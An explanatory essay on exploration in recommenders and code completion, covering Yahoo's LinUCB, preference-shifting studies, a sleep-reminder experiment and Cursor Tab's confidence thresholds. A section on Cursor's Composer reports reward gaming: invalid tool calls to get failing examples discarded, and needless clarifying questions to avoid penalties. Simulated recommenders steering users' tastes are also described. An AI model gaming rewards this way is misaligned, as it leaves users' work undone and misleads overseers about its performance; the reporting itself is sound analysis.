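LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than the basic ε-greedy method. Most of that gain came from using information about the visitor, since ε-greedy with the same information gained 10.8%. LinUCB's better exploration mainly helped the visitors the algorithms were learning from, who clicked 26% more often under LinUCB than under ε-greedy with the same information.

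### Replaying random traffic

Live tests are slow and expensive, and a bad algorithm annoys people, so Li and colleagues produced the numbers in the table by testing the algorithms on logged visits instead. The log dates from May 2009, when Yahoo picked the article at random for a sample of visits. The main week of data contained about 36 million of these visits.

To test a new algorithm, the researchers went through the log one visit at a time and checked which article the algorithm would have chosen. If it matched the article Yahoo had shown, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the user's response. If not, they skipped the visit. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 matches, so 36 million visits would leave roughly 1.8 million.

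Replay works because Yahoo chose articles at random, so a match depends only on what the algorithm already took into account about the visitor. If Yahoo had shown an article about iPods only to teenagers, replay could not show how retired people respond to it. Li and colleagues proved that, if visits are independent and come from a stable population, replay gives the same results on average as a live test. One random log can also test any number of algorithms, but the visitors who received random articles clicked about 44% less often than they would have with LinUCB's choices.

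*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) compared replay with Yahoo's live service over ten days in November 2009 and found very close daily click rates. Visitors to the live service often saw the same leading article several times, and the researchers suspected that each repeat made a click less likely, so before the comparison they had to count consecutive views of an article by one person as a single visit. The proof assumes that every visit is an independent draw from the population, but someone who has already ignored an article twice may respond differently the third time.

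### What exploration costs and what learning gains

Clicks are a better measure of what Yahoo loses from exploration than of what its readers lose. For *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked users directly. More than 600 people looked for a film to watch on a made-up streaming service, which showed five recommendations based on the films they had shortlisted so far. The researchers replaced between zero and five of these with random films.

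According to *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, Microsoft's account of the study, people who saw one or two random films reported no significant loss in how relevant, helpful or transparent the recommendations were. With more random films, their ratings fell and they interacted with the recommendations much less. Heavy exploration can therefore leave the system with fewer responses to learn from.

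This result is reassuring for panels of several items, though a test with six groups of around 100 people could easily miss a small loss. It is weaker evidence about services that make one suggestion at a time, because a user can ignore one bad film among five but gets nothing else when the only suggestion is bad. However, random films are close to the worst case, and a system that chose the films by expected value of information (EVOI) should learn more from each slot.

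Zielnicki and colleagues used their model of two million American Netflix subscribers to estimate how much personalisation adds to viewing. They estimated that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by only 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, the method it used ten years earlier, which infers tastes from patterns in what people watch. Either change would also narrow the range of titles people watch. Personalisation thus adds roughly an eighth to engagement in both the Yahoo and the Netflix estimates, although the Yahoo estimate counts clicks in a replay and the Netflix estimate relies on a statistical model of viewing.

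The Netflix model also implies that recommending a title triples an average subscriber's chance of watching it, though from a very low starting point. The model lets tastes depend on what a subscriber has watched before, whereas LinUCB assumes each article's weights stay fixed.

### Whether preferences stay fixed during a test

*Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment* (2018) reports that fixed weights were a poor assumption even at Yahoo. Over ten days and 45.8 million visits, readers' interest in articles changed, and an algorithm that detected and adapted to these changes got more clicks. This does not show that the recommendations changed readers, because news goes stale whatever a site recommends. Researchers have to vary the recommendations to test for that effect.

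In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested comic recommendations on live users. Comics take seconds to read, and few people have strong opinions about them. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and paid them $7.50 each. Every participant read 50 comics in under half an hour and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a conservative political series, a liberal political series, one about family life, one about office life and one of assorted gags. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed attention checks.

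The researchers assigned participants at random. Of the 316, 74 picked the next series themselves, 164 had one of four bandit algorithms choose for them, and 78 followed an order fixed in advance. Only those 78 provide the test of fixed preferences. Forty of them read the five series in rotation, and the other 38 read ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so if enjoyment of a series did not depend on what came before, their average ratings should have matched. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in rotation than in blocks:

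| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal political | +0.57 | −0.66 | +1.48 |
| Conservative political | +0.45 | −0.69 | +1.27 |
| Family | +0.29 | −0.39 | +0.78 |
| Gags | +0.13 | −0.56 | +0.64 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.65 | +0.55 |

Across all readers, the researchers found significant differences in ratings between rotation and blocks for the two political series and the family series. Occasional readers rated every series higher in rotation, while daily readers gave higher ratings in blocks, so the two effects almost cancelled out for gags and office comics.

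The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the subgroups contain only 16 to 23 people each. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling individual ratings rather than people, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. A lower rating for the tenth political comic in a row could reflect boredom that passes by the next day rather than a lasting change of taste, and few people read 50 comics in one sitting.

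Even temporary boredom would be a problem for a bandit algorithm. If the algorithm finds a reader's favourite series and keeps recommending it, she is in the same position as readers in the block condition. The ratings it collected while it was still trying different series may overestimate how much she will enjoy the favourite on its own. This may partly explain why the algorithms did little or no better than simple rotation. Their average total ratings ranged from 308 to 324 out of a possible 450, while rotation scored 317.

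### How recommendations could change preferences

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* turns three findings from psychology into rules for how a recommendation changes someone's tastes. In it, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) represent a user's tastes by a list of numbers, π, and an item by a list v of the same length. Mere exposure, the tendency to like familiar things more, becomes

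π(next) = π + γ(v − π)

where γ sets how far one recommendation moves the user. Suppose a viewer's taste for crime series is 0.2, a typical crime series is at 1, and γ is 0.1. One episode moves her to 0.28, and ten move her to 0.72.

The other two rules make different predictions for the same ten episodes. Under operant conditioning, her tastes shift towards crime series if the episodes are better than she expected and away from them if they are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, her enjoyment drifts back to its usual level whatever the service shows her.

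Curmei and colleagues cite experiments with differing results. In one, each extra showing of a made-up product raised people's ratings of its proportions by 0.2 on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. The researchers tested their own rules only in simulations and do not claim that the rules will fit data from real recommenders.

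If recommendations do change tastes, a system that maximises responses over a long period can score higher by moving users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, either because more content suits those tastes or because people who have them respond more. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. A recommender trained on long-run engagement drove the users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that optimised only for the next response did the same to a lesser degree.

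One proposal is to compare the changes a recommender causes in users' preferences with "safe" ones, such as the drift that would occur if recommendations were random, and to penalise the recommender for departing from them. In a simulation, the penalty reduced unwanted shifts, and users still engaged with the recommendations. It would also penalise a service that gradually got someone interested in opera, since random recommendations would probably not have done so.

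Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the incentive to influence users with an example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points of reward when it shows him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him after that. If the system gets no points for leaving Bob alone, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two rounds and puts it 800 points ahead after ten. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him, even if nobody intends it to.

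Judging every recommendation by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, a system following the same rule would keep recommending conspiracy theories to him indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues examine eight possible objectives, including the sum of reactions and the original preferences. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that in many settings the only acceptable action is to do nothing.

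They also point out that the rewards alone are not enough to tell whether an influence is bad. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with vegetables that Bob dislikes at first and later enjoys, the rewards could be identical, though many people would welcome that change in his preferences. Bob's responses show that his preferences changed, but judging the change requires a view about which preferences should count.

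### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Evidence from real services is harder to interpret than a simulation because researchers can't observe users' tastes directly. The most relevant experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

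The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the campaign. Between 1 am and 5 am, its recommender added a small bonus to the score of every reminder video for these users, making a reminder more likely to appear in their feeds. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most about 0.25% of a day's recommendations, and on most days it changed none.

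The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group and total use was 2.18% higher. The gap in total use was about 1% for the next six weeks and then faded, while late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. The calculation treats each day of a person's use as a separate observation, which overstates its precision. But even if each person's eight days carried no more information than one, both increases in the campaign week would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

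Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders worked as forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities rarely shows her any, so it collects few responses that could correct the mistake. The campaign showed her one anyway. When she watched, the recommender updated its estimate of her tastes, and it kept using the new estimate after the campaign ended.

Some of the evidence fits this account well. The campaign group's recommendations shifted for at least eight weeks, mostly towards categories that celebrity fans already tended to see. The share of games rose by 3.9% and that of anime by 2.5%, while that of books fell by 2.4%. Viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, did not change.

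Other evidence fits the theory less well. Celebrity entertainment, the category the recommender had supposedly learned most about, gained only 0.6%. The theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The implied effect on individuals is surprisingly large. Late-night use rose by an estimated 93% among people who received a reminder because of the campaign, even though the video generally lasted less than 30 seconds.

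The campaign group also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching of videos to people, because the recommender had learned what users already liked. But the same increase could have occurred if the campaign had changed users' tastes or habits, as happened to Bob. The researchers give reasons to doubt that the videos acted only as advertisements for celebrity content, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general increase in people's willingness to use the platform.

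The distinction matters less for viewers who are still awake at 3 am. The platform launched the campaign to reduce unhealthy late-night use, but late-night use rose because of how its recommender adapted to viewers' responses. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so the experiment cannot show whether the increase harmed viewers, or how much.

### Consent to live experiments

The comics readers signed up for a study and received payment. Yahoo and the video platform assigned people to conditions while running their services. Critics of such experiments object that people should know when they are research subjects and be able to refuse, and that accepting a website's terms of service, which few people read, is not agreement. Carroll and colleagues cite Kramer and colleagues' 2014 experiment on Facebook users as an example of altering people's moods for research. That experiment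 provoked this objection because it treated acceptance of the site's data policy as consent.

Defenders reply that there is no neutral alternative, because a service has to recommend something. A company that does not experiment still changes its recommender, but for everyone at once and without learning the effect. If the platform in the sleep campaign had shown the reminders to all its users, it would have had no control group and might still believe the reminders had helped them sleep. This is a good argument for comparing two versions that the company could reasonably have given to everyone. It does not justify giving people something the company expects to be worse for them, or testing on them without asking first.

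Another defence is that most tests do each user very little harm. One random film in a panel of five made no detectable difference to people's experience, and replay lets a company test many algorithms on the same sample of random visits. But the size of a change is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The sleep campaign changed a tiny part of people's feeds and apparently affected their nights for two months.

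Asking permission can also bias the results of an experiment. People who know that a platform is testing sleep reminders may go to bed earlier because they know about the test, and people who volunteer may differ from those who refuse. A company can reduce the first problem by asking for general permission to run tests and explaining each one afterwards. The difference between volunteers and refusers would still limit what the company can conclude about those who refused, but that is a weak reason to experiment on them without their permission.

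Asking users for approval after an experiment is a poor substitute for asking beforehand if the experiment may have changed what they want. Once recommendations have made Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will say he is glad he got them. Asking him beforehand avoids this problem and can still leave room for his tastes to change, because people can agree to some kinds of change and not others. A viewer might let a service try to interest her in documentaries but not let it experiment with how late she stays up.

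## Code completion that stays silent below a confidence threshold

Unlike Yahoo's front page, which always had to show some article, a code editor can show nothing, and often should, because a suggestion interrupts a programmer who is concentrating. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. She can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it by typing on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained Tab's model on users' responses. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and on each one it can make a suggestion or stay silent.

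### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's engineers attach a reward to each outcome. In the simplified version that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer would accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above 0 exactly when p is above 25%, because one acceptance makes up for three rejections. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

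To set any other threshold t, engineers can give 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the expected reward p − t. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a rescaled version of this rule for testing chatbots. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores 0. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

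The threshold depends on how much harm an unwanted suggestion does compared with the benefit of a wanted one. Jain gives no reason for choosing 25%, which may be only an illustration. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time:

t = (time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code herself − time to edit the suggestion after accepting it)

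If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, waiting for it takes none, writing the code yourself takes 20 and editing the suggestion takes 8, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. Every suggestion has its own threshold in principle, but the researchers could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula (their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time), so they relied on the probability of acceptance alone.

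Time is also an incomplete measure of the burden suggestions place on users. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, asked nine people to type sentences with and without suggestions. A wrong suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 50 milliseconds and a right one by about 9. In a simulation using these small delays, the best threshold for typing speed was 0, which means always suggesting something. Yet the paper cites earlier evidence that people do not want constant suggestions. People also differ in how many suggestions they want. Some developers told GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, that its suggestions were too eager, while others said they were not eager enough. A single threshold will therefore be wrong for some users, even if the model predicts acceptance perfectly.

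### Learning from rewards with the policy gradient

Cursor trains the Tab model to earn more reward by a method known as the policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation, s, is the state of the programmer's code, and the action, a, is a particular suggestion or silence. The policy is written π(a|s,θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. If J(θ) is the average reward, the direction in which to change the weights is

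∇J(θ) = E[R(s,a) × ∇log π(a|s,θ)]

The term ∇log π(a|s,θ) is the direction that makes action a more likely, R(s,a) is the reward that followed, and E is an average over the situations and actions that occur under the current policy. The model acts partly at random. Training makes each action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion half the time. Each acceptance raises that probability three times as much as each rejection lowers it, so the probability rises overall if programmers accept more than a quarter of these suggestions. The model never has to output an estimate of p, though Jain presumes that it represents something similar internally.

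The formula averages over the current model's own actions, so once the weights change, responses to an older model's suggestions no longer give a correct estimate. Replaying old responses, as Yahoo did, would not help much, because the number of possible code suggestions is practically unlimited and a new suggestion would very rarely match an old one. Cursor instead releases each updated model to users and collects fresh responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

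### Fewer interruptions, about as many acceptances

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was fewer interruptions. Jain does not give the acceptance rate itself, but if it was 30% before, rejections fell from 700 to about 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

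GitHub has published results for three 2025 updates to a similar Copilot feature. They come from randomised experiments known as A/B tests. The last column multiplies the two changes together:

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
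| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of Copilot's updates, only April's gave developers many more suggestions that they wanted. The May update responded to complaints about too many suggestions, and it seems to have removed unwanted ones while losing very few wanted ones. May would look like the better update if judged by acceptance rate alone.

The assumption that requests stay constant may not hold exactly. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests in programming software made by their employer, JetBrains. With more than 1,700 users in each group, completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, apparently because people changed how they worked and created more occasions for suggestions. The share of code that came from completion fell by 2.4%. In separate tests, a stricter filter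 raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48% but cut the share of completed code by 10% to 14%. Those cuts could be due to chance, since the groups had only 62 to 151 people, but some loss is likely when a filter hides suggestions that people would have accepted.

### Separate filters for Copilot

Cursor changed the model that writes the suggestions. A simpler option is to keep that model unchanged and add a small one that predicts acceptance. Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered Copilot's editor extension and found such a model. It computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language, the programmer's response to the previous suggestion and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it. The extension did not contact the language model if the score was below a default cut-off of 15%.

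Jain guesses that this score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the 15% cut-off implies that a rejection does about 18% as much harm as an acceptance does good, compared with 33% in Cursor's example.

Filtering before the model runs saves computation but is less accurate, because the filter can't use the content of the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues tested predictors on records of 168,807 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. A predictor with access to the suggestions ranked an accepted one above a rejected one nearly 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a predictor without access. The researchers therefore combined the two, and generated a suggestion only when the predictor without access was inconclusive.

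Their system could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. It would also have hidden about 6% of the accepted suggestions. A stricter setting would have hidden 53% of all suggestions and about a fifth of the accepted ones, while raising the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%. (The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula undercounts the acceptances that the filter would hide.) Programmers had accepted only about 12% of the extra suggestions hidden by the stricter setting, so hiding them makes sense if the threshold for showing a suggestion is a 15% or 25% chance of acceptance, but not if it is 10%. These results come from past records, and the researchers did not test how programmers would respond to seeing fewer suggestions.

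In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) deployed a filter that used signals such as typing speed. The filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. If the number of requests had stayed constant, the total number of accepted suggestions would have risen by about a fifth. Removing suggestions cannot by itself increase that total, so something else probably changed too. Most of the developers were new to such tools and may have got used to the assistant during the study, which had only nine active developers and no control group.

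### What silence hides

If a model overestimates the chance that a user will accept a suggestion, the editor shows it and the user's rejections reveal the error. Underestimates are much harder to correct because the editor withholds the suggestion and so records no response to it. The short-video platform's recommender may have had the same problem with celebrity videos before the sleep campaign forced it to show some.

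The policy gradient makes the problem precise. Take a policy with a single weight, the log-odds of showing a suggestion, and let q be the probability of showing it. The average push on that weight is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

If p is 40% and q is 50%, the push is 0.0375. If q has fallen to 1%, the push is about 25 times weaker, even though the suggestion is just as good. At q = 0, learning stops. A large model may still learn from similar situations in which it does make suggestions, but only to the extent that they resemble this one.

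JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for training new ones. This makes the product noticeably worse for users, so its filter models have less data to learn from. A less disruptive method is to show a small random sample of the suggestions that fall below the threshold. If the estimated chance of acceptance is 20%, each trial has an expected loss of 0.05, or 5 for a hundred trials. If the true chance turns out to be 40%, every later suggestion of that kind has an expected gain of 0.15, so the gains could soon exceed the loss expected from the trials.

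Programmers can also show that the tool was wrong to stay silent by asking for a suggestion. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, trained a filter on data from a plugin that lets programmers do this with a keystroke. They treated each request as a sign that the programmer wanted help at that moment, even if she rejected the suggestion. This fills in some of the missing data, but only for moments when programmers think to ask.

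The tool could also generate a suggestion without displaying it, then compare it with what the programmer writes next. A match would show that the prediction was right, though she might still have preferred not to be interrupted. A mismatch would be less informative, because she might have accepted the suggestion if it was better than what she wrote.

Missing responses can also affect some people more than others. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), the share of earlier suggestions a developer had accepted was one of the two most important predictors of acceptance. A filter that uses this information will show fewer suggestions to someone who has rejected many. If she rejected them because they were bad, and the model has since improved, the filter will be slow to adjust because it collects few new responses from her.

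### Whether accepted code is good code

Pressing Tab shows that a suggestion looked useful at that moment. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that rewarding acceptance would favour short suggestions, since the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible length, and used a model trained on Copilot data to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, the highest-scoring version was just the first token, a word or part of a word. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, so some of this bias may reflect what Copilot showed.

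GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for acceptance, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. But an early version of its reinforcement learning then produced overly long completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to penalise those.

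If a programmer keeps suggested code, that is better evidence that it was useful than the keypress that accepted it. Thakkar found that Copilot checked whether accepted code was still there at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after acceptance, allowing for some editing. Ten minutes is enough time for a programmer to notice that a suggestion does the wrong thing, but many bugs take longer to appear. Rejection is an imperfect signal too, because a suggestion with the wrong details can still remind a programmer of the function she was looking for.

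*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tracked code quality over a longer period. It compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The study covers Cursor's more autonomous features as well as Tab, and projects that chose to adopt Cursor may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Still, it shows why a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of a healthy project.

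Programmers' own impressions may not be conclusive either. In their JetBrains study, de Moor and colleagues cite a finding that acceptance rates closely track how productive programmers feel, and a trial in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, but its result is a reason to measure programmers' work as well as their opinion of it.

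### Composer and the gaming of rewards

In March 2026, Cursor described using live user responses to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can collect responses, update the model, test it and release it in about five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but both measures are based on what happened after the model finished the task.

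During training, Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as one to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward favoured them even when the request was clear. The engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

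Both tricks exploited outcomes that carried no penalty. For Tab, a reward of 0 for silence is reasonable, because the programmer did not ask for anything and can keep typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer replies with an unnecessary question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. The clarifying questions fit this argument poorly, since the reward Cursor calculated from live use encouraged them and the engineers had to step in. Models can also game their rewards on artificial tasks. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor warned that this made the model more prone to gaming its rewards, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for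 long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

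## Matching the specificity of a suggestion to confidence

When a code editor has low confidence in its next suggestion, it can show nothing. An assistant with low confidence about which film someone wants to watch can also suggest something broader, such as a genre. A broader suggestion is more likely to be right but less useful, so how specific a suggestion is should depend on the system's confidence at each level of specificity.

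### Training models to give coarser answers

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four language models to match the specificity of their factual answers to their confidence. In their illustration, a model asked repeatedly when Albert Einstein was born gives different days and months but always the year 1879. The training teaches it to answer "1879" instead of guessing a full date or saying "I don't know", which would leave out the year it consistently gets right.

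To build the training targets, the researchers asked each model when and where people in a set of 1,640 prominent figures were born and died. They collected 20 answers to each question. The target was the most specific value that at least 16 answers shared, in wording taken from the model's own answers. Answers that named different cities, for example, might still share a country. If the answers did not agree on anything, the target was "I don't know". The researchers did not check whether the shared value was true, so a model can learn to repeat a consistent mistake. Gemma gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's year of birth in all 20 answers, but he was born in 1893.

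A small second set of targets, with 5% of the training weight, came from questions with correct answers at several levels of specificity, such as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". The researchers tested whether the model gave each correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones. The target was the most specific answer that passed, as long as every broader one passed too.

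They then tested the models on people left out of the training. An exact date scored 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18, while a correct city scored 1 and a correct country 0.51. A wrong answer scored −1 and no answer 0. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100. "Fixed level" means cutting all the untrained model's answers to one level, such as the year, which the researchers chose afterwards to give the best possible score:

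| Model (parameters) | Dates: untrained | Dates: trained | Dates: fixed level | Places: untrained | Places: trained | Places: fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM (1.2 billion) | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral (3 billion) | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen (9 billion) | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma (31 billion) | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

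The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question. They also matched or beat the best fixed level, though only three of those six differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better on dates by always giving just the year. The gains depend on the penalty for errors. When the researchers scored wrong answers as 0 instead of −1, training lowered all four models' scores on places.

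The results were mixed on kinds of question the training had not covered, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company. All four models gave more correct answers, with Qwen rising from 20% to 53%. The researchers also compared each model's new answers with its old ones, ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The three smaller models' answers got better more often than they got worse, but Gemma's got better in 14% of comparisons and worse in nearly half. In most of the cases where Gemma did worse, it had replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer. As the training intended, all four models switched to less specific answers more often on questions where they had been less confident.

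### How tastes differ from facts

The experiment concerns facts only. When the uncertainty is about a person's tastes, agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence, since a model may suggest the same famous thriller 20 times just because many people like it. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) describes a film recommender that generates recommendations repeatedly from the same conversation, measures how much they vary, and aims to ask questions that reduce the variation. But the recommendations could all agree and still be wrong for the viewer.

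Specificity also affects confidence differently for preferences than for facts. Anyone born on 14 March 1879 was born in 1879, so a model has no reason to be less sure of the year than of the day. But a viewer can love one heist film and dislike the rest, so a system may reasonably be more confident that the viewer will like a particular film than that they will like its genre.

The most useful difference between uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about facts is that an assistant can ask the user about preferences. Most users can't tell it when Einstein was born, but they can usually say what they feel like watching. Their answer may change by next week, so the assistant may need to ask again.

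### Choosing between a film and a genre

Suppose a service is 80% confident that a viewer wants a heist film tonight, and 30% confident that she wants one particular heist film. Naming the right film is worth 10 to her and naming the right genre is worth 4, because she still has to find a film herself. A wrong suggestion of either kind costs 2. The expected values are:

Film: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6

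Genre: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8

The service should name the genre. If its confidence is p in the film and g in the genre, naming the film has a value of 12p − 2 and naming the genre has a value of 6g − 2, so the film is the better suggestion when p is more than half of g. If g is 80%, for example, p must be above 40%. Saying nothing has a value of 0, so it is the best choice only if p is below 17% and g is below 33%.

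The threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong suggestion. The service should name the film above 32% if there is no penalty, and above 53% if the penalty is 8. The threshold also depends on how much searching the genre leaves to the viewer. Naming the genre leaves her little searching if the service has only five heist films, but nearly all of it if there are 2,000.

### What a refusal reveals

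Specificity also affects how much the service learns from the response. Suppose the viewer always accepts a suggestion that matches what she wants and refuses any other, and that she wants a heist film whenever she wants this particular one:

| | Confidence in the film | Confidence in the genre |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestion | 30% | 80% |
| She accepts the film | 100% | 100% |
| She refuses the film | 0% | 71% |
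| She accepts the genre | 37.5% | 100% |
| She refuses the genre | 0% | 0% |

After she refuses the film, confidence in the genre is (g − p)/(1 − p) = 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. It falls only a little from 80% because most of that 80% came from other heist films. But if she refuses the genre, that rules out every heist film.

This makes a mistaken refusal of a genre more damaging. Suppose viewers turn down 20% of the suggestions they want, perhaps because they misread them. Confidence in the genre should then still be 44% after a viewer refuses the genre, and 74% after a viewer refuses the film. A service that treats a refusal of the genre as final would hide every heist film from someone who may well want one.

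The Adaptive Place Advisor, an early spoken assistant for choosing restaurants, treated refusals at the two levels differently. In *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004) explain that when a user refused a restaurant, the system lowered its rating of that restaurant but not of the cuisine or price range. If the user declined to answer a question about parking, the system ignored parking for the rest of the conversation.

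They don't attribute the refusal to the cuisine because the user has often asked for it. The formula gives the same result. If g is 100% because she requested Chinese food, it stays at 100% after she refuses one Chinese restaurant. But the system also learned nothing about features she had not mentioned, such as price. If a user refuses five expensive restaurants in a row, the refusals are probably evidence about her price preferences.

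If the service can make two suggestions, it can start broad and then narrow down. If the right film is worth 6 more than the genre alone, naming the genre first, and then the film if she accepts, is worth 3.6 on average. Naming the film first and falling back on the genre is worth 3.2, compared with 2.8 for naming only the genre.

### Sets, questions and hedges

A service can also show several specific items. If it is 30% confident in one film and 20% in another, the pair contains the right film half the time. Assuming that comparing the two takes no effort, the pair is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is more than the genre is worth. The second film helps only if it suits the viewer on nights when the first does not. For the same reason, the best sets in Bayesian elicitation tend to be varied.

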